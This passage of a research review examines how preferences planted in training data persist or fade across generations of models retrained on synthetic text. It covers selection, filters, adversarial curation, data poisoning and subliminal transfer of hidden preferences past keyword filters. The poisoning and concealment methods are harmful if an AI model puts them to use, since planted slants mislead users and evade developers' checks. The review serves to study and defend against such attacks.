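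Other sampling settings can remove rare answers immediately. Guo and colleagues combined a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the majority answer in Example A has a probability of 96.9%. It passes the 95% threshold alone, so the planted view disappears in one generation.

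These settings make it harder to attribute the results of Guo and colleagues to a prior. Temperature and nucleus sampling would make rare constructions rarer even if the network copied its training data exactly. When the researchers varied the temperature, the reversal in their measure of structure came after two generations at 0.5 and after four at 1.0. They interpret a low temperature as a narrower channel between generations, which speeds up convergence to the prior. But a low temperature also biases the text by itself. Sampling without temperature scaling or nucleus truncation would better separate the effect of the prior from that of the sampling method.

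### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

A network can distort shares even when the software samples at *T* = 1. Gilestro ran several kinds of network through the same generational loop and compared them with exact copying. The recurrent and feedforward networks, which generated sequences, smoothed the distribution. They collapsed more slowly than expected from drift but retained spurious items. The image autoencoder sharpened the distribution and collapsed faster.

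He could reproduce each departure by adding one setting to the exact model, a temperature for sharpening or a mutation rate *u* for smoothing. The mutation rate turns a share *p* into (1 − *u*)*p* + *u*μ, where μ is the answer's share in some prior distribution. This has the same form as the Bayesian learner above, with *u* equal to *s*/(*n* + *s*).

Smoothing reverses the outcomes of the two examples. If a network spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the possible answers in each generation, the planted view in Example A rises from 6% to about 10% after ten generations, because an even split between two sides pulls it toward 50%. Without planting, the view would also rise, from 2% to about 6.6%. In Example B, an even split gives each brand its human share of 10%, so the planted brand falls from 14% to 13.6%.

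Smoothing may also lead a network to occasionally produce an answer that was missing from its training data. Gilestro therefore warns that counting the surviving items overstates how well such a network has preserved the original distribution, and he instead measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. By the same reasoning, a planted answer that appears once in a thousand replies might be a by-product of smoothing rather than a remnant of the planting.

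Gilestro made these comparisons on small networks, not on language models. A single network may also do both, immediately losing some rare variants when it is fitted to human text and then losing others more slowly because of smoothing. That could explain why OPT-125m departed from drift first in one direction and then in the other in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*.

### Biases that models already had

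A bias can spread through a lineage without anyone planting it, and several studies have followed political or demographic biases over generations. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied political slant in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model was fine-tuned on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This fine-tuned model, generation 0, rewrote every article by continuing its title and each successive block of 64 tokens. The next generation trained on the result, and so on to generation 10. A separate classifier, which scored 0.92 out of 1 on human articles, labelled the political leaning of the output.

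Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 produced 46.8% right-leaning and 47.9% centrist articles. The right-leaning share was 53.7% in generation 0 and peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 before levelling off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so the right-leaning share grew almost entirely by replacing left-leaning articles, the smallest group. Either an existing leaning or sharpening would produce this pattern. The software chose its output deterministically instead of drawing tokens at random, which is the most extreme form of sharpening. Human text was still used as prompts in each generation, which may explain why the right-leaning share levelled off well below 100%.

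Keeping 10% of the real articles in each training set reduced the right-leaning share in generation 10 to 41.9%, and accumulating all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%. Both are well below the peak but above the one-third share in the human articles. Wang and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that both methods effectively mitigate the bias, but an experiment added in the later version complicates this conclusion. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on centrist articles only, the centrist share of its output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even though they kept 10% of the real articles.

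They describe this as a failure to prevent amplification. But every real article in that experiment was centrist, so the output moved towards the 100% centrist share in the training data and never exceeded it. As with documents planted in the human pool, keeping the original text preserved the slant.

Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and declining text quality have different causes inside the network. Among 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 whose weights changed in step with the bias and 1,033 whose weights changed in step with text quality, with 389 in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, chance would produce an overlap of about 364. The figures are consistent with two unrelated processes, but correlations cannot establish what causes either. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers trained and tested their classifier on human journalism, whereas the output had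 become largely incoherent by generation 10.

Wang and colleagues cite similar evidence from classifiers. In a 2024 study of fairness feedback loops by Wyllie and colleagues, classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favoured certain labels over successive generations. A classifier labels existing items, so this study shows a skew in decisions and does not directly measure how often a model would express an opinion unprompted.

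Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied associations between gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for five rounds of further training. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, so models wrote only about 52% of the text. In the few-shot version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones.

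For the main measure, the model read a real biography and chose the person's profession from two options. The score is the squared difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, averaged across professions, so a higher score means a larger gap. Some lineages kept training the same model, while others restarted from an earlier one in every round.

| Lineage | Gap after human text | After round 1 | Highest | After round 5 |
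|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Same model, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Restarted model, seeded | 13.18 | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Restarted model, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The existing gap widened. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors. The gap also widened in the restarted lineages, where only the text could carry the change from one round to the next. However, most of the increase in the restarted seeded lineage came in the first round, with no steady rise afterwards, which fits a one-off distortion better than a compounding bias.

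Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four lineages while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. Later rounds are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises professions less well for everyone can appear fairer. In the lineage that kept training the same model on seeded text, MMLU accuracy fell from 42% to 32%. With few-shot text it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, and the gap returned almost to its starting level.

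They also emphasise that perplexity improved throughout the recursive runs, but they measured it on each round's own training data. Model-written text becomes easier to predict, so this improvement does not show that the model got better at predicting human text. The study covers one small model and one type of bias, and its main results have no error ranges. Its other bias measures are also inconsistent. In the same-model seeded lineage, the score on one test of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while on another test the share of stereotyped sentences the model preferred fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

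## Selection of generated text by users, filters and attackers

People and software usually select among model outputs before any reach the next training set. A user posts one draft out of four, a search engine ranks some pages above others, and a developer discards text that fails a check. If these choices favour one answer even slightly, they push its share up in every generation. A low sampling temperature also has a consistent effect, but it only helps answers that are already common, whereas selection can raise the share of even the least common answer.

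### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose an answer has a share *p*, and each copy of it is 1 + *s* times as likely to enter the next training set as a copy of any other answer. Its share in the next generation is then

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *ps*).

The relative advantage *s* is negative if selection works against the planted answer. A filter that keeps 90% of planted answers and 80% of the others gives the planted ones an advantage of 12.5%. Selection multiplies the planted answer's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1 + *s* in each generation. The table shows the planted share after ten generations under the replace regime, ignoring chance. These and the other worked figures for Examples A and B below are new calculations.

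| Relative advantage | Example A, from 6% | Example B, from 14% |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| −1% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 15.2% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 29.7% |
| 50% | 78.6% | 90.4% |

If the software sampled at a temperature of 0.8, each text expressing the planted view in Example A would have to be about twice as likely to enter the training set as a text expressing the rival view, just to keep the planted view at 6%.

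Population geneticists add selection to the Wright–Fisher model in the same way, by giving the favoured type a reproductive weight of 1 + *s*, as *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* explains. With *n* answers per generation, the probability that the answer eventually takes over is approximately

(1 − exp(−2*nsp*)) / (1 − exp(−2*ns*)).

Motoo Kimura derived the general result in 1962, and *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives it in this form. It holds strictly only for large populations and weak selection, according to *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*.

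If an answer has a share of 0.1% and an advantage of 1%, and each generation contains 10,000 answers, its chance of taking over is (1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−200)), or about 18%, compared with 0.1% without the advantage. The sample contains ten copies on average, and when the advantage *s* is small, each copy has a chance of about 2*s*, here 2%, of leaving descendants that persist. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is again about 18%. However, through the advantage alone, the share would take about 1,400 generations to rise from 0.1% to 99.9%.

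The next table applies the formula to Example A, also with 10,000 answers per generation.

| Relative advantage | Chance of takeover from the human share of 2% | From the planted share of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 0 | 2% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 70% |
| 1% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Planting affects the outcome most when selection is weak. An advantage of 1% is enough that the minority view would almost certainly take over without planting, so planting only gives it a head start of about 115 generations.

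An advantage of 1% would also be hard to notice. Over ten generations, it adds 0.6 percentage points to the planted share, less than the share's typical drift of 0.75 points. A developer who compared the answers before and after filtering would see the share rise from 6% to 6.06% on average. Detecting that change would take about 700,000 filtered answers, even if the developer knew the original share exactly.

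### Users who pick the outputs they like

Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four pictures for each request and lets them choose one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from what users liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect of making this kind of choice, called curation, before every round of retraining.

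In their model, a user sees *K* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is a reward that measures how much users like the output. If *K* is very large, retraining multiplies each output's share by e^*r* and rescales the shares to add up to one. For two answers, this is the selection formula above, with 1 + *s* equal to e raised to the difference between their rewards. The effect is weaker when *K* is smaller. Suppose users who see the planted view in Example A beside its rival pick it two times out of three. One round of curation then raises its share from 6% to 7.9% if users choose between two outputs, to 9.3% with four and to 11.3% with a very large number.

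Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each generation trains only on curated output, the average of e^*r*, where *r* is an output's reward, rises every time by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^*r*. The rise can stop only when all remaining outputs have the same reward, which they show is the highest available at the start. The models converge to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with that reward.

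Outputs that tie for the highest reward therefore keep their original proportions relative to one another. Suppose that in Example B, users like the planted brand and four others equally, and the remaining five slightly less. Curation gradually eliminates those five, and the planted brand ends with 26.8% of the recommendations. Without planting, it would have ended with 20%. The planted excess grows from 4 to 6.8 percentage points, even though users never favoured the brand over the other four.

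This process resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward to people's judgements and train a model to increase it, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that, for very large *K*, *t* rounds of curated retraining produce the same distribution as one run of this training with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. Training on curated web text can therefore act as preference training, even if no developer designed it that way.

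Experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, tested the theory. A model generated 50,000 images per round, and simulated choices selected 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes took over the output within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever label it chose. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A planted preference could likewise become more common under a selection criterion unrelated to its content.

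### How much human data holds selection back

Using real images for two-thirds of each training set kept the class proportions roughly equal, although the average reward still rose before levelling off.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the lineage stays within a fixed distance of the human distribution if curated output makes up less than 1/*K* of each training set. This holds because choosing among *K* outputs can multiply an output's share by at most *K*. With four drafts and 10% curated text, no answer can settle at more than 1.5 times its human share, however much users like it. The minority view in Example A could then reach at most 3%.

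Outside that range, selection can outweigh a substantial amount of human text. The table shows where the minority view in Example A settles if a fixed part of each training set is fresh human text, the rest is the latest model's output, and selection gives the view a constant advantage.

| Relative advantage | 10% fresh human text | 50% fresh human text |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
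| 10% | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 10.5% |

These levels are the same with or without planting, so a high share in a late generation may be due entirely to what users like.

### Curators who disagree

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to raters whose preferences differ, as real users' do, and proves that successive model generations still converge if enough of each training set comes from a reference source.

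Users' opposing preferences do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose half of the users would pick the planted view in Example A over its rival two times out of three, and the other half one time out of three. If they choose between two drafts, the view's share stays at 6%. With four drafts, it rises to 6.4% in one generation. The planted view usually appears in at most one of the four drafts, and its supporters can pick that draft every time they see it, while its opponents can only ignore it. Supporters raise the view's share among their choices by 55%, whereas opponents lower it by 41%. With four drafts and these preferences, the view's share grows once about 43% of users support it.

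Some curators may want to distort the result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that recruits people to choose outputs on a competitor's platform. A fraction φ of the choices follows the attackers' reward, and the rest follows the reward of genuine users.

The main condition concerns the covariance between the exponentials of the two rewards, measured over the model's outputs. If it is positive, outputs that appeal to the attackers also tend to appeal to genuine users, and the users' average reward still rises to its maximum. If it is negative, the users' average reward is no longer guaranteed to reach its maximum and may fall or oscillate.

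A planted preference can still grow despite this kind of robustness. Suppose genuine users care about clear writing and not about brands, while 1% of curators also care about clear writing but pick one brand three times as readily as the others. The covariance can be positive, and users may be as satisfied as ever. Yet with many drafts to choose from, that 1% gives the brand an advantage of about 2% while the brand is rare. Genuine users resist the planted answer more if they dislike it. If their choices put a rare answer at a 10% disadvantage, attackers with the same threefold preference would have to make up about 5% of curators to keep its share from falling.

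In Wei and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, simulated users preferred some classes to others, and attackers reversed 20% of the recorded comparisons between images. Carefully chosen reversals led the model to produce mainly the classes users liked least. Random reversals did less damage, although results varied considerably from run to run. Image quality did not noticeably decline, so monitoring quality alone would not have revealed the attack.

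Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on the users' reward, so a negative covariance removes the guarantee but does not prove that the reward falls. In the experiments, real images moved the class proportions towards those in the real data, but not towards the classes that users preferred. Wei and Zhang count this as a failure because they measure success by user satisfaction. If success is instead measured by the erosion of a planted preference, the real data helped, because a return to the human distribution erodes that preference.

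### Preferences that change with the model

These models hold users' preferences fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the model and its users influence each other. Users choose outputs that match their current preferences, the next model trains on those choices, and the users' preferences then move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

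Without real data, this system has many possible end states. In each, the model produces a single item and users' preferences match it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that an item with a large enough initial advantage reaches this state, which they call "winner lock-in". Their theorem applies only if the item already makes up at least three-quarters of the output and users' preferences are already close to it. A planted answer at 6% or 14% is far below that threshold, although it might still reach lock-in.

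The experiments started from a smaller share but gave the item a different advantage. On CIFAR-10, the proportion of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially wanted only aeroplanes. Cats became dominant instead when users initially wanted only cats. With β set at 0.01, the original preference still carried about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds, so the setup was close to curation with a fixed preference. The results therefore show the effect of users' initial preference more clearly than any effect of the model on its users.

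Wei and colleagues also prove that with enough real data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. A preference planted once in the model, or even in its users, would then have no lasting effect. When 90% of each training set was real, the proportions of all ten classes stayed close to equal from both starting points. The theorem does not cover this run, because with the experiment's settings its condition would limit curated output to less than one part in ten billion of the training set. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants behind this limit are worst-case values, and the experiment suggests that far less real data is enough.

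The researchers also looked for ways to protect rare classes with less real data. When the real data contained equal amounts of each class and made up half of each training set, four protected classes fell to between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output, below the target of 8%. When the real data deliberately included more of those classes, all four stayed above the target with only a third of each training set real. A developer could protect a genuine minority view in the same way, but would first have to decide how common it should be.

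### Users who absorb a model's views

The remedy of adding fresh human text relies on people continuing to write as they did before. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users instead adopt beliefs from a model and feed them back to it as training data, until the population holds a false belief too confidently to change it.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all estimating an unknown quantity. Users make their own noisy observations and also learn from the AI's estimate, which combines theirs. Neither the AI nor the users account for the other repeating what it has heard, so both count the same evidence repeatedly. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and users give the AI's belief a weight λ₂, each exchange multiplies the strength of old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is above 1, the repeated evidence outgrows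 the new observations and early errors become permanent. Otherwise, the group converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to make early errors permanent. A preference planted early could act as the initial error, although the model describes a quantity with a true value, which many questions of taste or politics lack.

To simulate the process in words, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, hold opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their views, then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But GPT-4.1-Nano also played the authority, so its own leanings may have determined where the opinions converged. The copies also received no new evidence from outside, which pulls the group back to the truth in the mathematical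 model.

Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. Over the longer term, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

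Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Users may have brought different tasks to the new versions. People who discuss a narrower range of concepts also do not necessarily agree more about them. The data cover only one side of the loop, since they do not show whether later models learned any belief from these users.

Even without selection, a weak version of the loop would make part of a planted excess permanent. Suppose 10% of each training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model. If people also move a tenth of the way towards the model's share in each generation, an excess of four points settles at about 1.9 points, in both the model and the population. If half of the training data is human and people move only a hundredth of the way, it settles at 0.04 points. This assumes that nothing else influences people's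 opinions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fact-checking and model abilities that do not come from human data might counteract the loop, but they leave the effect of both as an open question.

### Publication that mirrors and publication that rewards

Users are only one source of selection. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, in which the text that enters the public record reflects what models already generate, from normative publication, which rewards quality, correctness or novelty. He studies models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words but can look several words ahead before choosing what to publish.

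Under descriptive publication, the stable states are those in which looking ahead no longer makes a difference and patterns that extend beyond the model's normal window have disappeared from the text. Normative publication can maintain such patterns if the quality standard requires them and the rule is gradual rather than a sharp cut-off. Riis illustrates this with an artificial language of five words, but it is unclear how much longer-range structure survives, because the caption of his graph gives 2.57 bits and a label on it gives 0.109.

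The theorem concerns patterns across several words, not how often a particular answer appears. Under descriptive publication, the stable states allow an answer to have many different shares, so a simple preference for one brand could persist. A preference that depended on something the user had mentioned several paragraphs earlier would be more vulnerable. Under normative publication, the outcome depends on the standard used to select text. Riis notes that this standard can be an explicit test of success for code or proofs, but that selecting open-ended prose may reinforce what editors and readers already favour.

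### Filters as selection against a plant

Riis lists deduplication, ranking and verification among the filters that shape the public record, but he does not measure their effect on any particular view. That effect depends on how the planted text differs from the text it competes with.

Deduplication lowers the share of whichever side has proportionally more duplicates. If the planter in Example A publishes 426 identical documents, removing duplicates leaves one, and the minority share falls from 6% back to about 2%. If the planted documents all differ and half of the majority's documents are copies, deduplication raises the minority share to 11.3%. Deduplication acts mainly when the planted documents first enter a corpus, because a model that has learned the preference can express it in new words each time, leaving few duplicates to remove.

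A quality filter may neither favour nor penalise a planted preference if the text carrying it is as well written as the rest. It could still slow the preference's erosion by favouring polished model output over human writing. Suppose a collection contains equal amounts of model and human text, and the filter keeps 90% of the model text but only 60% of the human text. Human text then makes up 40% of the training set, so under the replace regime the planted excess shrinks by 40% per generation instead of 50%.

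Fact-checking can remove an invented crash-test result but is of little use against a recommendation that makes no factual claim. Where it applies, its effect accumulates. A check that removed a fifth of the planted side's answers in each generation would reduce the share in Example A from 6% to 2% in about five generations under the replace regime. The share would then keep falling, because the genuine minority's answers would fail the same check. Wei and Zhang raise a similar concern that filters that discard unusual choices could remove the genuine preferences of minority groups along with those of attackers.

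### When a commercial or political slant would gain

Selection would probably have little effect on many commercial slants. Users who find two cars equally suitable have little reason to prefer an answer that names one of them. A planted brand could still gain if its recommendations differed from the others in a way users noticed. Suppose that in Example B users prefer definite answers, and that 90% of the planted recommendations are definite, compared with 60% of the others. Curation would raise the planted brand's share at first, but the advantage would fade as vague answers disappeared for every brand, and the share would level off at 19.6%. An advantage that comes from the product itself has no such limit, because selection cannot transfer it to rival brands. Selection would work against a brand that disappointed its buyers if their experience influenced which answers they chose or published.

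Users are more likely to select for or against political slants, because they often care which side an answer takes. If only 2% of users supported the planted view in Example A, matching its share among human writers, and the rest opposed it as strongly as in the earlier example, its share would fall from 6% to about 3.6% after one round with four drafts. Its share would grow on a platform where most users supported it. A developer who trained a model on that platform's most popular answers would import the preference, even if the platform's users were a small part of the public.

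## Whether a planted preference appears in the text a model generates

Chance, fresh human text and selection can change the share of planted answers in a training set only if the set contains answers to questions that the preference affects. For example, a model that favours one car brand shows that preference when someone asks about cars, but its answers about cooking or tax law may not mention cars.

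### Queries that rarely touch the subject

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures how much planted content reaches synthetic instruction data. In its scenario, one developer trains a model on partly poisoned text. A second developer sends that model many ordinary queries and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker controls the poison but not the queries.

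The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a few thousand examples, 2% of which were poisoned with a sentiment about Donald Trump, a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, or a claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. They then measured the infection rate, the proportion of synthetic answers that contain the poison.

After training on poisoned question-and-answer pairs, the model gave the false value of *e* in every test, but only 0.22% of its synthetic answers contained it. Infection rates for all three subjects were mostly below 0.3%, with a maximum of 1.10%. The result for the company recommendation is less informative because the poisoned model rarely made the recommendation even when tested, doing so in at most about 5% of tests.

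Liang and colleagues attribute the low rates to the queries, few of which concerned a poisoned subject.

| Queries in the set | Share on the poisoned subject | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 939,343 | 0.09% | 845 |
| 160,800 | 0.23% | 370 |
| 939,343 | 0.24% | 2,250 |
| 3,201,061 | 0.00% | at most 160 |

The two equal-sized sets are presumably one collection checked for two subjects. Poisoning more of the first model's training data, even 40% of it, would not make the second developer ask about the subject more often. But Liang and colleagues also found that an attacker can overcome this barrier.

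The infection rate is a share of all answers, not just answers to one question, so it can be low even if the preference has not eroded. A rare topic mainly reduces the number of relevant answers the next model can learn from.

The next table gives a rough estimate for Example A, comparing a topic as rare as Trump or *e* in these datasets with an invented common topic that makes up 2% of queries. The last column assumes that the next generation starts from a clean model whose prior is centred on the human share and has the same weight as 100 answers, as in the earlier example of a Bayesian learner.

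| Topic's share of queries | Answers generated | Relevant answers | Planted answers | Expected excess in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 5,000 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 points |
| 0.09% | 939,343 | 845 | 51 | 3.6 points |
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 6 | 2 points |
| 2% | 939,343 | 18,787 | 1,127 | 4 points |

For the rare topic, a dataset of 5,000 answers has a 76% chance of containing no planted answer. With 939,343 answers, even the rare topic passes on most of the excess. A topic's rarity therefore limits transmission strongly in small datasets but only weakly in very large ones.

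### Narrow and broad preferences

A preference for one brand is narrow, because few queries give a model a chance to express it. A cheerful or flattering tone can affect almost every answer, so it might appear in all 5,000 answers in a small dataset. A political leaning falls between the two, since it may affect answers about taxes, history or immigration but hardly any about code. If a tenth of the queries were relevant to it, the small dataset would contain 500 relevant answers instead of 4.5.

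Experiments on broad traits can overstate how well a narrow preference would survive. The study of political slant in GPT-2, for example, used only news articles, so every document could lean one way or the other.

In instruction data, the developer's choice of queries determines how often a subject comes up. A developer building a shopping assistant would write many of its queries about brands. On the web, the frequency of a subject depends on what users ask and which answers they publish. A subject can make up a tiny share of web text and still appear in many documents. The invented corpus from the first section has 10,000 relevant documents, which is only 0.001% of the total but over 2,000 times the 4.5 relevant answers in the small instruction dataset.

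Free-form text also gives a model more chances to bring up its favoured subject unprompted. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) asked models with a strong preference for some animal to write a short story or explain how a computer works. Many of these models mentioned the animal in their answers, even though they did not name it when asked for their favourite. An excess of four points would presumably show up this way far less often.

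### Subliminal learning

A model can pass a preference to another model through text unrelated to that preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) saying that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences without the system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

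In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the filter removed 23–38% of the outputs, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, the effect appeared for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes but not for other animals.

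Skills can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers became better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than the teacher.

Subliminal learning can pass on a preference even when its topic rarely comes up, because every sample can carry part of the signal. But the preferences in these experiments are extreme. Nief and colleagues told their teacher to think about cats all the time, whereas the planted view in Example A appears in 6% of answers. None of these studies tested such a small shift. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that teachers with stronger preferences generally passed on more than otherwise similar teachers, so a four-point excess would probably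 have a much weaker effect.

### How numbers can carry a preference

A model uses the same parameters for everything it writes. An instruction to love owls changes the model's internal activity, which alters its probabilities for animals and, slightly, for numbers. A student that starts from the same parameters can reproduce the altered number probabilities by making much the same internal change, and it then acquires the preference too.

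The best evidence for this account comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). They approximated the system prompt's effect with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, its expression of the preference fell by more than half.

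They also compared 16 animals. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the model favour that animal, and students did not acquire a preference for it either. A preference for an obscure brand that a model barely represents might likewise fail to pass to students through unrelated text.

Other proposals concern which tokens carry the signal. Zur and colleagues suggested that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, which then appear more often. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without those linked tokens and traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

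Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone are enough to transfer a preference. They replaced the numbers in each training sequence with numbers drawn independently at random, according to how often each came first in the teacher's outputs. The new sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Earlier tests on larger assistants had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

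### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Cloud and colleagues concluded that a preference transfers through numbers only if teacher and student share a base model or behave very similarly. Tang and colleagues tested this with models whose training histories they could compare. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students had learned from teachers with no planted preference.

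| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these counts are well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared base model, though it was far stronger with one. The Pythia models have only 160 million parameters, and many of the strongest transfers between different models came after training so long that it damaged the models' general language ability.

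Subliminal learning therefore works best when every generation is fine-tuned from the same base model, and Vo and colleagues still detected an owl preference after ten generations in such lineages. If every generation starts from new random parameters, an excess of four points would probably have little effect on text about other subjects.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to each of the model's matrices. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the addition can change a matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has about 65,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

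Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning a LoRA artifact. In their experiments with 10,000 sequences, preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

Feng and colleagues dispute this interpretation. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, students named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time after rank-1 training and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, transfer was strong at every rank and with full fine-tuning.

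Their explanation is that limiting the size or complexity of the update favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit its numbers. A student with few examples and many trainable parameters can memorise the sequences instead. At the higher ranks, training 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences did not make up for the lack of new ones.

The evidence now favours Feng and colleagues' view that transfer does not require LoRA, especially as Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. But for each setting, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer without making the student incoherent. A developer who chose the learning rate for other reasons might see less transfer.

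Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on context is independent of their claim about LoRA. In one run, they trained a student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's own system prompt. A developer who tested the student under only one prompt could miss the preference.

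### Social bias in benign-looking text

Number sequences do not represent ordinary training data well. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, used stories and code instead. The teacher models had weakened safety training and a system prompt that stated a stereotype, such as that men are better leaders. A keyword filter removed outputs that named the targeted group, and a language model then removed those with subtler references to it.

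The researchers tested the students on questions such as who would make a more effective leader. The questions gave too little context for a definite answer, so the correct answer was always "unknown". After training on stories, the bias score averaged over four stereotypes rose by 25.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 in Mistral-7B and 16.4 in OLMo-2-7B. After training on code, it rose by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively.

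These gains probably overstate how much of the stereotype passed on. The score is

bias among the answers × (1 − accuracy) × 100,

so it can rise when a student merely stops answering "unknown". If the bias term stays at 0.5 while accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the score rises from 5 to 25. The main results also compare each student with the original model, not with one trained on similar text from an unbiased teacher, and they report the highest score reached during training.

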